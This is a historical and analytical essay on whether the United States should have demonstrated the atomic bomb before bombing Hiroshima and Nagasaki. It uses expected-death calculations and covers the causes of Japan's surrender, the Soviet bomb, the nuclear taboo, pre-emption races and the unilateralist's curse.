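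### How the Scientific Panel changed the question

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report*, one of Stimson's aides falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, so he left the report with an assistant. Arthur Compton attached a note criticizing the committee for ignoring the probable net saving of lives from using the bomb. He also thought that if nobody used it in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what to expect in the next.

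It is unclear whether Stimson read the report. Von Hippel and Yoshida say he responded to it by consulting the Scientific Panel. But Kirstein cites a memorandum of 26 June, ten days after the Panel had replied, in which Harrison told Stimson about the report. Harrison also wrongly described it as rejecting any use of the bomb against an enemy at that time.

In their reply of 16 June, Compton and colleagues wrote that they could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". As von Hippel and Yoshida observe, this changed the audience for the demonstration from the allies to Japan. It also changed the aim from convincing other governments that the United States would accept limits on the weapon to making Japan surrender. The demonstration Franck proposed could have achieved its original aim even if Japan fought on.

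The Panel considered international relations and recommended that Britain, Russia, France and China be told about the weapon before the United States used it, and be invited to suggest ways to cooperate. This might have reduced resentment of American secrecy, but it would not have shown that the United States was willing to refrain from using the weapon.

Compton, Fermi, Lawrence and Oppenheimer had claimed no "special competence" in political, social and military problems, yet their conclusion depended on a judgment about what would persuade Japan's leaders to surrender. Their two-page reply did not describe any demonstration they had considered or explain why it would fail.

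Lawrence may have had doubts. On 9 August his friend, the physicist Karl Darrow, wrote that Lawrence had favoured a demonstration and had argued about it with the other scientists for about an hour. Lawrence answered on 17 August, after Japan had surrendered, that the discussion had lasted perhaps ten minutes. He recalled that Oppenheimer had argued most strongly that only destroying a city would be convincing.

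### Duds, stocks and interception

Stimson's 1947 article in *Harper's* gives fuller reasons for rejecting a demonstration. He wrote that even a successful test in New Mexico would not prove that a particular bomb would explode when dropped from an aircraft. The bomb had to explode at a set height, and engineers could not check the mechanism for this in a ground test. He thought nothing would have hurt the effort to obtain surrender more than a warning or a demonstration followed by a dud.

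That danger would have been much greater if the United States had announced the explosion in advance. If an unannounced bomb had failed and sunk in deep water, Japan's leaders might never have known what it was. They might have recovered a bomb that failed over land, but that was also true of one dropped on a city.

Stimson also wrote that there were "no bombs to waste". The United States had one uranium bomb and one plutonium bomb ready in early August, and expected another plutonium bomb in the second half of the month. If the Army had used one of the first two in a demonstration, it could still have attacked one city within days, but would have had to wait one or two weeks longer to attack a second. After Trinity, Oppenheimer suggested to Groves that they could use the uranium bomb's fuel in several bombs of the plutonium bomb's type, although this would have taken longer. The shortage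 of bombs was a reason to avoid long delays, but it did not force a choice between an immediate attack and an invasion, because the planned landing on Kyushu was twelve weeks away when the Army bombed Hiroshima.

Members of the Interim Committee feared that Japan might shoot down the aircraft or move American prisoners to the demonstration site. Japan could have done either only if it knew roughly where and when to expect the explosion, so the United States could have avoided both problems by giving no notice or by exploding the bomb on its own territory. But a demonstration in America would have required Japanese witnesses to travel to an enemy country during the war, and their government to believe them when they returned.

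The committee also worried that a demonstration would take away the bomb's shock value, but that mattered only if the demonstration failed to bring surrender. Japan's leaders might then have concluded that the Americans were reluctant to attack a city, or taken the next threat more seriously because they had seen the weapon work. Nobody had evidence from a comparable case to judge which reaction was more likely.

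### Tokyo Bay or a forest

Von Hippel and Yoshida examined two demonstrations that the Panel probably considered. One was a night-time explosion over Tokyo Bay. The bay is about 15 kilometres across, so a bomb could have exploded over the middle without damaging the shore, although it might have hit fishing boats or coastal ships.

The flash from a demonstration would have been spectacular but brief, since the light from a 20,000-ton explosion peaks after about 1.5 seconds and falls to a tenth of its peak by about 8 seconds. Few officials would have happened to be looking, and those who were might have been blinded. The explosion would also have left nothing to inspect the next morning.

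The other possible demonstration was to bomb an uninhabited forest in the mountains within 50 kilometres of Tokyo. People in the capital would have seen the flash, and the bomb would have felled and burned trees over an area 3 kilometres wide. Von Hippel and Yoshida compare this with the 1908 explosion of a space rock over Siberia, which flattened trees that were still visible decades later. Japanese scientists could have measured the damage and estimated the bomb's power, but ministers would have had to imagine its effect on a city.

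Japanese leaders might have refused to believe even strong evidence. After Hiroshima, the army received accurate reports of the destruction, but military leaders reportedly told the cabinet that the explosion could have come from a conventional bomb. They also told the public that a white cloth would protect people from the flash. They could have played down the destruction of a forest too. But Hiroshima was 700 kilometres from Tokyo, and most ministers had to rely on the army's account, whereas they could have visited a burned forest near the capital themselves. Von Hippel and Yoshida say only that a demonstration there would "possibly" have had as much effect as the attacks on the two cities.

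### Warnings and surrender terms

Bard (1945), in *Memorandum on the Use of S-1 Bomb*, proposed giving Japan two or three days' warning, which would not have used up a bomb. He also suspected that the Japanese government was looking for an opportunity to surrender. He suggested that after the Potsdam conference, American envoys could meet Japanese representatives somewhere on the coast of China, describe Russia's position, give some information about the bomb, and pass on any assurances that Truman wished to make about the emperor.

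Bard saw little to lose by this, and he did not think anyone in the country could give a useful estimate of its chances. "The only way to find out is to try it out," he wrote. He was arguing for an experiment that carried little risk before an irreversible step. The risk was small only if the talks were short, however, and arranging a secret meeting with an enemy might have taken longer than three days.

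Stimson also wanted to warn Japan, but not necessarily about the bomb. In the first of two memoranda published by the State Department, he proposed a carefully timed call to surrender from the leaders of the United States, Britain and China, and from Russia if it had entered the war. In the second, on 16 July, he wrote that the psychological moment to begin warning Japan had come. The Potsdam Declaration threatened "prompt and utter destruction" without mentioning an atomic weapon. A more explicit warning would have told Japan's leaders what they faced, but without an explosion they could have dismissed it as propaganda.

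Leo Szilard concentrated on surrender terms. He first circulated a petition on 3 July, and in a covering letter he opposed, on moral grounds, using the bomb "in the present phase of the war". In the revised version of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), he and 69 co-signers asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless the United States had published its terms in detail and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Even then, they wanted Truman himself to decide in light of the moral responsibilities involved.

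Neither version of Szilard's petition proposed a demonstration or a warning about the bomb. At the project's Clinton Laboratory in Tennessee, 18 scientists supported his first version but replaced its last paragraph with a call for convincing warnings that Japan would face a new weapon if it refused to surrender. Two of their colleagues, George Parker and D. S. Ballantine, answered with a counterpetition in which they accused Szilard of endangering security and predicted that people would come to regard the bomb as an ordinary weapon.

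Szilard's petition differed from government policy more than Kirstein acknowledges. Kirstein argues that the difference was small because the petition allowed an attack if Japan rejected American terms. But the petition also required that Japan know those terms in detail, and the signers could reasonably have denied that it did, since the Potsdam Declaration left out the emperor's future. They had also asked the president to decide whether to use the bomb after a refusal, which the order of 25 July did not require.

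Truman never saw the petition. Szilard gave it to Compton on 19 July, and it passed through Compton's superiors to Groves, who kept it until 1 August before sending it to Stimson's office. Officials there decided that forwarding it would serve "no useful purpose", particularly while Truman was abroad.

### What the Chicago scientists voted for

Compton also had Farrington Daniels, the director of the Chicago laboratory, poll its scientists. According to Foreign Policy In Focus' *If They’d Listened to the Scientists*, Daniels asked which of five procedures came closest to their own choice of how "any new weapons that may develop should be used in the Japanese war". Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported 150 votes:

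| Procedure | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the weapon in the way "most effective in bringing about prompt Japanese surrender at minimum human cost" to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| "Give a military demonstration in Japan", then a renewed chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Hold an "experimental demonstration in this country" with Japanese representatives present, then offer a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
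| "Withhold military use" but demonstrate the weapon publicly | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the weapon as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

People have used this result to support opposite conclusions. JF Ptak Science Books (2008) points out that 87 per cent of voters accepted some military use, while 72 per cent wanted a demonstration first. Both figures are correct, and they overlap because most of those who wanted a demonstration were prepared to see the bomb used if the demonstration failed.

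The harder problem is that the ballot does not show what voters understood by a "military demonstration". Kirstein notes that the phrase could mean a limited attack on a military target, but people often used it as a euphemism for bombing a city. If the 69 voters who chose it had an attack in mind, 61 per cent of the scientists supported attacking a target in Japan at the outset. If they meant an explosion that would harm nobody, 83 per cent wanted a harmless demonstration before or instead of an attack.

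Compton chose the broader reading, or at least benefited from it. When Washington asked for his opinion on 23 July, he said he agreed with the majority and that the bomb should be used, but no more drastically than surrender required. Unless a military demonstration could include an attack, his answer is inconsistent with the Panel's support for direct military use.

The poll had other limitations. Daniels left out the Argonne Laboratory and the patent division, and about two-thirds of the remaining academic staff voted. The ballot offered neither a warning without an explosion nor clearer surrender terms. It is uncertain whether the voters knew that the bomb worked. The published transcription of Daniels's report dates the vote to Thursday 18 July, two days after Trinity, but 18 July was a Wednesday. JF Ptak Science Books places the poll before Trinity, which would fit the previous Thursday,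 12 July.

### When a demonstration is worth the delay

A simple calculation shows what supporters and opponents of a demonstration needed to know. Suppose an immediate attack would kill C people and end the war. A demonstration would delay the end by an average of w weeks, while the war killed L people a week. It would have a probability p of bringing surrender by itself. If it failed, the attack would follow and kill C people after all. The expected deaths are:

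- Attack now: C
- Demonstrate first: wL + (1 − p)C

A demonstration is better if

pC > wL

The left side is the average number of people the demonstration would save from an attack, and the right side is the number who would die because of the delay.

In an illustrative case, C is 200,000 (Newman's figure for deaths from the two bombs), the war kills 20,000 people a week, and a demonstration delays the war's end by two weeks. The delay then causes 40,000 deaths, so a demonstration is better if its chance of success is above 20 per cent.

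The Panel applied a stricter standard. A demonstration with a 30 per cent chance of success was not "likely to bring an end to the war", but in this example it would reduce expected deaths from 200,000 to 180,000. The Panel's conclusion would still be right if the chance were 5 per cent or the delay much longer. Franck's plan to seek United Nations approval before any attack might have taken months. With an eight-week delay, the chance of success would have to exceed 80 per cent to reduce expected deaths.

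| Change to the example | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Count only American deaths during the delay, at 1,000 a week | 1% |
| The war kills 92,000 people a week | 92% |
| Each enemy civilian counts half as much as anyone else | 40% |
| Each enemy civilian counts a tenth as much | A demonstration is never better |
| A failed demonstration reduces the shock of the attack and adds two more weeks of war | 33% |

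The figure of 92,000 a week comes from Newman's estimate that probably 400,000 people a month were dying under Japanese occupation in Asia. He complains that critics and defenders of the bombings usually leave these people out. The philosopher R. M. Hare argued similarly in 1972 that a moral judgement about Hiroshima must also consider those who would die if the war did not end quickly. If Newman's estimate is right, no demonstration could justify a delay of more than about 15 days.

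Newman multiplies his monthly estimate by at least five, because most Japanese leaders questioned later said Japan would not have surrendered before 1946 without the atomic bombs. This calculation compares the attacks with never using the bomb. If the United States had followed a failed demonstration with an attack, the delay could have been a few weeks. His argument is therefore much stronger against withholding the bomb than against delaying an attack briefly for a demonstration.

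The rows on enemy civilians are based on the assumption that no enemy civilians die during the delay. If Japanese civilians were also dying in conventional raids, giving them less weight would reduce the harm of delay too. Enemy civilians have no weight in the poll's wording about harm to American forces. On that view, C is zero and a demonstration isn't worth even a day's delay.

A short warning needs a much lower chance of success to be worthwhile. If Bard's notice had delayed the end of the war by three days, it would have needed a chance of surrender above about 4 per cent at 20,000 deaths a week, or 20 per cent at Newman's rate. It could also have saved people who left the city in time. At 20,000 deaths a week, a warning that reduced the toll of the attack by a tenth would have been worthwhile even with no chance of surrender.

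### Failed bombs and the next war

The risk of a dud makes a demonstration harder to justify. If bombs never fail, an unannounced demonstration is better than an immediate attack when a bomb would have more than a 20 per cent chance of bringing surrender. If one bomb in ten fails to explode, a working bomb must have more than a 22 per cent chance. If the United States also announced the demonstration, and a dud encouraged Japan to fight for another four weeks, the threshold would be about 27 per cent. Stimson's concern about duds was therefore a good reason not to announce the time and place, but in this example it does not rule out a demonstration.

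The effects on later wars could matter more than any of these figures. Suppose a future nuclear war would kill 50 million people, and a demonstration lowered the chance of that war by a tenth of a percentage point. This would save 50,000 lives on average, more than the 40,000 lost during the two-week delay, so a demonstration would be better even if it had no chance of persuading Japan. If it raised the chance of such a war by the same amount, it would need a 45 per cent chance of bringing surrender to be worthwhile.

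Franck and his colleagues believed that restraint would make international control possible, and so make a future nuclear war less likely. Compton believed that people would accept the sacrifices needed for lasting peace only if they had seen what the bomb could do. Von Hippel and Yoshida also doubt that a harmless demonstration would have created as strong a taboo against nuclear weapons as the destruction of two cities did. The scientists in 1945 disagreed about whether a demonstration would make a later nuclear war more or less likely, and nobody then could estimate these effects to within a tenth of a percentage point.

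## What followed the bombings and what it says about the arguments

The scientists and officials who argued over the bomb in June 1945 made forecasts about Japan's surrender, a Soviet bomb and later nuclear wars. Japan surrendered eight days after the attack on Hiroshima, the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. Some of the forecasts fit these events well, but that does not show that the attacks caused the events or that a demonstration of the bomb would have changed them.

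### From Hiroshima to the surrender

Much of the dispute about why Japan surrendered depends on when each piece of news reached Tokyo. In Japanese time, the sequence was:

- **6 August.** The United States bombed Hiroshima. According to Frank (2025), in *The Atomic Bombing of Japan Was Justified*, Tokyo knew only that something horrific had happened there until Truman announced what the weapon was.
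- **7 August.** Truman's announcement arrived at about 1 a.m. Foreign Minister Shigenori Togo reported it to the cabinet that afternoon. The army minister, Korechika Anami, dismissed it as propaganda, and the cabinet sent a team to investigate. Togo also cabled Naotake Sato, the ambassador in Moscow, to press for an answer to Japan's request that the Soviet Union mediate an end to the war.
- **8 August.** At noon Togo learned that the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, would see Sato at 11 p.m. Tokyo time. At 4.40 p.m. Togo met Emperor Hirohito, who said the war should end as soon as possible. That evening the cabinet secretary received a physicist's report that the bomb was atomic. At 11 p.m. Molotov handed Sato a declaration of war.
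- **9 August.** Soviet troops invaded Manchuria, and Tokyo heard of it from a news agency at about 4 a.m. The Supreme War Council, the six men who controlled Japan's war policy, met that morning and learned of Nagasaki during the meeting. Three of them wanted to accept the Potsdam terms if Japan could keep its imperial house. The other three also insisted that Japan disarm itself, run any war crimes trials and remain unoccupied.
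- **10 August.** In the early hours Hirohito sided with the first group, and Japan offered to surrender on the one condition.
- **11–13 August.** Byrnes replied that the emperor would be subject to the Allied commander, and the council split again.
- **14 August.** Hirohito ordered acceptance. Army officers tried that night to find and stop the recording of his surrender speech, which went out on the radio the next day.

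### The bomb or the Soviet Union

Sadao Asada, a Japanese diplomatic historian, thought it extremely unlikely that Japan would have surrendered in August without the atomic bombs. His best evidence is that on 8 August, before the Soviet Union entered the war, Togo told Hirohito that the new bomb was an opportunity to end the war, and Hirohito agreed. Frank adds that when Hirohito explained his decision on 10 August, he cited the bombing of Japan, the danger of unrest at home and his loss of faith in the plan to defeat an invasion, but did not mention the Soviet Union.

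Hasegawa (2007) argues in *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion* that Japanese leaders who wanted to end the war were not yet ready to accept the Potsdam terms. Togo's cable of 7 August shows that he still hoped for Soviet mediation after Hiroshima. The council did not meet for three days after the first bomb, but it met within hours of the news that the Soviets had invaded Manchuria. Admiral Soemu Toyoda, a council member, later told American interrogators that Soviet entry into the war had done more than the bombs to hasten the surrender.

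The time of Togo's audience with Hirohito supports Hasegawa. The Foreign Ministry's postwar record put it in the morning, but the official annals of Hirohito's reign, published in 2014, give 4.40 p.m. In *Reconsidering the Atomic Bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki by the United States*, Chijiwa (2025) points out that both men would have known by then about Sato's appointment with Molotov. He doubts that they would have given up on mediation a few hours before they expected an answer. Hirohito may have been telling Togo to hurry the talks with Moscow.

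Official statements are poor evidence for either side. Hirohito's broadcast to the public mentioned a "new and most cruel bomb", while his message to the armed forces two days later mentioned the Soviet Union but not the bomb. The cabinet had cut a sentence about the failed mediation from a draft of the broadcast. In private, the navy minister, Mitsumasa Yonai, called both the bombs and Soviet entry gifts from heaven, because they let the government stop the war without admitting its fear of unrest at home.

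Ward Wilson's *The Winning Weapon* (2007) goes further than this evidence allows. Wilson argues that Japan had two plans for getting better terms, and that both could still have worked after Hiroshima but neither could after the Soviet invasion. The invasion did make the first plan, mediation, impossible. The second was to inflict heavy losses on an American landing, and an army report of September 1945 maintained that Soviet entry had not directly affected the army's confidence in that battle.

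Hasegawa has the better explanation of why the council took up the Potsdam terms on 9 August. It is harder to know what the bomb or the Soviet entry into the war would have done alone. According to IEER, an American research institute, Hiroshima led the Soviet Union to enter a week earlier than agreed, so the bomb may have helped bring about the entry that Hasegawa considers more important. In a reply to Asada on History News Network, Hasegawa accepts that the two had a cumulative effect.

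Hasegawa thinks that Soviet entry without the bombs would almost certainly have ended the war before 1 November, the planned date of the Kyushu landing, and that the two bombs without Soviet entry probably would not have. Barton Bernstein considers surrender by November "far more likely than not" with Soviet entry, blockade and conventional bombing. Asada saw a possibility that Japan would have held out longer, which is compatible with Bernstein's view. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey claimed in 1946 that Japan would have surrendered by November without either the bombs or Soviet entry. Bernstein showed that the survey's interviews did not support this claim, and Hasegawa agrees with him.

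### Whether a demonstration could have worked

Frank's account mostly supports the Scientific Panel. Japan's leaders had learned from their own failed bomb project how slowly a country accumulates fuel for a bomb. Some in the navy therefore argued that the Americans might have only one bomb, or that foreign opinion would stop them from using more. They doubted the size of the American arsenal more than the power of the weapon, and an explosion in a forest would have shown them only the power.

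The second explosion suggested that there were more bombs. A demonstration followed by an attack would also have produced two explosions, and would have destroyed one city instead of two. Even if Frank is right about what Japan's leaders doubted, it does not follow that the first bomb had to fall on a city.

If Hasegawa is right, a demonstration before 9 August would probably have failed to bring surrender, and so would an attack on a city, because Tokyo was still waiting for Moscow's answer. Hasegawa argues that Japan's leaders were prepared to sacrifice millions of lives to preserve the imperial system, so the number of dead in Hiroshima was not among their main concerns. Once Moscow had refused, a harmless explosion might have given Yonai and his colleagues the excuse they wanted to surrender, though a weaker one.

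His reading supports waiting for the Soviet Union to enter the war more than it supports a demonstration. *Learning from Truman's Decision* quotes Marshall's advice that Soviet entry might be "the decisive action levering them into capitulation". On 17 July Truman wrote in his diary that Stalin would be in the war by 15 August and that this would finish the Japanese.

Suppose the United States had held the bomb until 22 August, a week after that date. Using the earlier example's figures of 200,000 deaths from an attack and 20,000 a week from the war, the 16-day delay would have been worthwhile if Soviet entry had more than a 23 per cent chance of bringing surrender by itself. Frank estimates that about 250,000 non-Japanese civilians died each month under Japan's wartime empire, or some 58,000 a week. Using that figure instead raises the threshold to about 66 per cent. This is somewhat too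 high, because many of these people were dying of hunger and disease, which did not stop on the day Japan surrendered. We can't tell from Bernstein's estimate whether the chance exceeded either threshold, because it covers the months to November rather than a single week.

### The three days between the bombs

Japan's leaders had very little time to react to Hiroshima before the second attack. The physicist's report arrived on the evening of 8 August, and the bomb fell on Nagasaki late the next morning, while the council was holding its first meeting since Hiroshima. American planners had scheduled the second attack for 11 August but brought it forward because of the weather forecast. If they had kept to that date, Japan's first offer to surrender would already have been on its way.

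The second bomb seems to have changed few minds in Tokyo. Before news of Nagasaki arrived, the prime minister, Kantaro Suzuki, had told the council that the war could not go on. Anami then suggested that the Americans might have more than 100 atomic bombs, but he still wanted to fight. Even Asada considered the attack on Nagasaki unnecessary for the surrender, though he thought it probably confirmed what Hiroshima had shown.

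The bombing of Nagasaki is the clearest case in which waiting would have been justified. It killed roughly 70,000 people. If the war was killing 20,000 people a week, a three-day pause would have been justified by at least a 12 per cent chance that the second attack was unnecessary, or about 35 per cent using Frank's higher estimate of the death rate. Nobody in July could have known that Japan would make an offer on 10 August, but planners could have known that a government needs more than three days to identify a new weapon and agree on a response, and Handy's order made no allowance for that.

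### The Soviet bomb

Franck and his colleagues predicted that revealing the bomb would start an arms race at once. Stalin had already begun his own project during the war. In September 1942 his government ordered work on uranium to resume, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov took charge of a laboratory the following year. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist and spy at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets a description of the plutonium bomb weeks before the Trinity test. But Kurchatov had little uranium, and his project was tiny compared with the American one.

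The Soviet Union expanded its bomb effort after Hiroshima. On 20 August 1945 Stalin's government set up a special committee under Lavrenty Beria, the former head of the secret police, with wide powers over industry and labour. The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after Trinity. The Chicago scientists had thought a rival might need three or four years to overcome the American lead, and the Interim Committee had put that lead at three to ten years. Groves's estimate of up to 20 years was much less accurate. The Chicago scientists were too pessimistic in expecting rivals to draw level in eight to ten years, since the Soviet stockpile did not match the American one in size until the late 1970s.

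A demonstration would probably not have delayed the Soviet test. Franck wanted Soviet representatives to watch it, and they would have told Stalin that the bomb worked. Fuchs had already given the Soviets the design, which supports Newman's doubts about how much time secrecy would have gained. A demonstration might have made Stalin feel less threatened than the bombings did. The University of Exeter's *The 80th anniversary of Hiroshima* argues that the attacks sped up his pursuit of territory in East Asia instead of restraining it. Even so, David Holloway, a leading historian of the Soviet project, doubts that greater American openness would have stopped Stalin from wanting his own bomb.

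### The failure of international control

In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan for international control to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of production and inspect the rest. The United States would give up its bombs only when this system was working, and no great power could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, wanted to ban the weapons and destroy existing bombs before any system of control was set up. In December, days after Kurchatov started his first reactor, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council, and it never took effect.

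Franck's committee had warned that a surprise attack could destroy the trust needed for such an agreement. The failure to reach one is consistent with that warning, but a simpler explanation is that the two governments disagreed about who should give up an advantage first. They would have had the same disagreement after an explosion in a desert, because the United States would still have had the bombs and the factories, and Stalin would still have been reluctant to admit inspectors.

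Timing might have mattered more than the choice of target. Franck and his colleagues wanted the United States to offer to renounce the weapon when it first demonstrated it. Baruch made a more conditional offer ten months after Hiroshima, when Beria's programme was well under way. No government made the early offer, so the events of 1946 are weak evidence about how Stalin would have answered it.

### Two cities and the nuclear taboo

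Compton had argued that the world needed to see what the bomb could do. Parker and Ballantine, in their counterpetition, expected people to come to regard it as an ordinary weapon. Chatham House's *Eighty years on from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the world should not forget* (2025) notes that the two attacks remain the only use of nuclear weapons in war. This fits Compton's view better than Parker and Ballantine's.

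In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945 partly to a moral norm that restrained American leaders even against countries without nuclear weapons. She describes the norm as developing over many years through protest and diplomacy, rather than being created in 1945 by the sight of two ruined cities.

Her critics give more weight to self-interest. Leaders feared Soviet retaliation, often lacked a suitable target, and did not want to set a precedent that others might follow. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about a strike on a terrorist laboratory. About a fifth preferred nuclear weapons when conventional ones were equally likely to succeed, and about half did when nuclear weapons were twice as likely to succeed. Few of the people who preferred nuclear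 weapons can have considered them forbidden, although a president's reasons may differ from the public's.

If the destruction of the cities created the restraint, that restraint should have appeared first among the people who knew most about the destruction, and before the Soviet Union could retaliate. Truman's decision on 10 August to stop the atomic bombing is the best evidence of this kind. He had just read reports from Hiroshima and had no nuclear rival to fear. He gave horror at the killing as his reason, but four days later he was considering a third attack.

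Other Americans learned more slowly what the bombs had done. American Heritage describes how condemnation by church leaders grew as the effects became known. Groves publicly called radiation sickness "a pleasant way to die", but early American and British studies of the victims helped to discredit this claim. The National Security Archive's *80th Anniversary of the Atomic Bombings* (2025) published more of these records. A demonstration in a desert would have produced no such victims, which is a good reason to think it would have frightened people less.

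Some kind of taboo against using nuclear weapons existed by 1953, when President Dwight Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed in a meeting that they would have to destroy it. Evidently they felt constrained by the taboo but did not share it. After the American Castle Bravo test in 1954, fear of fallout strengthened the taboo, even though the test was not an attack. Governments also agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972, although no biological attack had destroyed a city. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki probably made the nuclear taboo stronger and perhaps made it develop earlier, but these cases make it doubtful that a taboo required the bombings.

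People can approve of the attacks without being willing to repeat them. The Spectator Australia's *Beware the Nagasaki and Hiroshima revisionism* (2025) reports that 85 per cent of Americans considered the bombings justified in 1945 and 35 per cent do today. About a third were unsure in a 2025 Pew Research Center survey. The United States thus refrained from using the bomb in Korea while most of its citizens still approved of its use on Japan. Chatham House now warns of low public awareness and loose talk of "limited" nuclear war. If restraint depends on the memory of the two cities, it should weaken as the last survivors die, whereas restraint based on fear of retaliation should last longest between countries that can destroy each other.

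### Judging the decision by what people knew

A good decision can turn out badly. In the earlier example, a demonstration was the right choice even though it had a 70 per cent chance of failing to bring surrender. If it had failed, historians would probably have explained why burning a forest could never have made Japan surrender.

Lawfare observes that people can entertain the case for the bombings only because the bombings appear to have ended the war. Chijiwa argues that even proof that the bombs caused the surrender would not show that American officials had judged well beforehand. He imagines that if an invasion had taken place, its defenders might have written that the emperor could not have decided to surrender, that Anami would have brought down the cabinet, and that the fall of Tokyo was unavoidable.

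American officials had reason to expect a long war. At Potsdam, Allied military planners assumed that organised resistance would end on 15 November 1946. In July and August, intercepted radio messages showed that Japanese forces on Kyushu were far larger than expected. Frank concludes that no plausible president would have withheld the bomb when an invasion looked so terrible. But he also shows that Admiral King moved on 9 August to have the landing cancelled. If the landing was never going to happen, the bomb did not save the soldiers who would have died in it. The bomb should then be compared with Soviet entry into the war, continued conventional bombing and a blockade that might have starved millions of Japanese civilians. Those alternatives are still a strong argument for ending the war quickly.

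Historians can say most about counterfactuals that cover only a few days, because the people involved left records of what they were waiting for and what they argued about. They can say with some confidence that Japan's leaders were still hoping for mediation on 8 August and that Nagasaki did not break the deadlock. They can say much less about how many bombs it would have taken to force a surrender without Soviet entry into the war, a question Hasegawa admits he cannot answer. They also cannot test how the Cold War would have gone without Hiroshima.

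Officials knew from Japan's diplomatic cables that Tokyo was relying on Moscow, so they could have addressed this weakness in their plan without hindsight. At Potsdam, according to Chijiwa, Stimson suggested that Japan might surrender if the ultimatum included a promise about the emperor, a warning about the bomb or Stalin's signature. The declaration included none of them, and Japan took the missing signature as a sign that mediation was still possible. Chijiwa thinks Stalin would probably have signed. The cables also showed that Togo had rejected unconditional surrender even with the imperial house preserved. That made a promise about the emperor look less useful, but it was no reason to leave Japan hoping for help from Moscow.

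## How rivals change the value of waiting

In the worked example, waiting for full information is worth 8 and deploying now is worth 4, if nobody else acts during the wait. American officials could not assume this about the hydrogen bomb in late 1949, because the Soviet Union had just tested an atomic bomb.

Suppose a rival deploys during the wait with probability r, which leaves whoever waited with v instead of 8. Waiting is then worth 8(1 − r) + vr on average. This is more than 4 as long as

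r < 4/(8 − v)

If the rival takes the whole benefit, v is 0 and waiting is better as long as r is below one half. If the rival's deployment also does harm and v is −4, r must be below one third for waiting to be better. If a latecomer can still get most of the benefit and v is 3, waiting is better as long as r is below four fifths.

Two advisers can therefore have different reasons for disagreeing about whether to wait. One may think the rival is likely to move, while the other thinks coming second would be ruinous. Intelligence about the rival's plans helps estimate r but doesn't help settle a dispute about v.

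### Why everyone can move too early

The rival faces the same calculation. Suppose two developers get 8 each if both wait. A developer that deploys gets 4 whatever the other does, and one that waits while the other deploys gets 0. Each should wait if it thinks the other is less than 50 per cent likely to deploy. If each puts that chance at 60 per cent, both deploy and get 4, although neither wanted a race. Reliable information about each other's intentions would be enough to prevent this.

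Information is not enough to keep both developers waiting if going first is worth more than waiting together. Suppose a developer that deploys alone gets 10, and the other figures stay the same. Each should then deploy regardless of what it expects the other to do, so each again gets 4 instead of the 8 it would get if both waited. To avoid this, they need an agreement that makes deploying early less attractive.

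Economists call it pre-emption when a firm acts early to stop a rival from acting first. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, showed that with two firms the threat of pre-emption can eliminate the advantage of going first. For example, suppose that being first to launch a product is worth 2 in year 1, 4 in year 2, 6 in year 3, 8 in year 4 and 10 in year 5, because the product improves. The second firm always gets 4. Each firm would like to be first in year 5, but if it expects the other to launch then, it can launch in year 4 and get 8. The other firm can foresee this and launch in year 3. The same reasoning brings the launch forward to year 2, when going first is worth no more than going second. If the two could have launched together in year 5 for 7 each, the race has left each of them 3 worse off.

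Firms can still wait when moving first gains them little. If a joint launch in year 5 is worth 9 to each firm, and launching first at an earlier date is worth no more than that, neither has a reason to move first as long as it expects the other to wait. Fudenberg and Tirole proved a general version of this. They also found that the first firm's advantage need not disappear when there are more than two firms.

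Uncertainty about the market can also slow a race, because it raises the value of waiting. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* models two firms in a market that grows unpredictably. If demand is volatile enough, the only equilibrium is for both firms to invest at the same time, on the date that is best for society. This result concerns uncertain demand, not uncertain harm to other people, which firms may partly ignore.

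The value of waiting depends on whether rivals can overtake the leader, as well as on the size of its lead. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that under some conditions a firm with a tiny head start can make its rivals give up, depending on whether a firm that is behind can leapfrog the leader. A leader whose rivals have given up has time for more tests, but one that a rival could overtake with a single discovery has to hurry even with a long lead. Franck and his colleagues counted on an American lead of several years when they argued for keeping the atomic bomb secret.

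### The unilateralist's curse

A technology can also arrive too early even when nobody is competing. Suppose five laboratories can each publish a dangerous discovery, and all five care only about the common good. Each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that publication would do good. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. With ten laboratories, it is about 65 per cent.

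Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem and proposed that people in such a position should be reluctant to act alone. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compared it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. Similarly, a laboratory that alone wants to publish should ask why four others with similar aims decided against it. To keep the total chance of a mistaken publication at 10 per cent, each of the five would have to cut its own chance of error to about 2 per cent.

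A rule against acting alone can also block good projects. The table assumes that each laboratory judges correctly 90 per cent of the time, whether the project is harmful or beneficial.

| Who must approve | Harmful project goes ahead | Beneficial project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 41% | Over 99.9% |
| At least three | 0.9% | 99% |
| All five | 0.001% | 59% |

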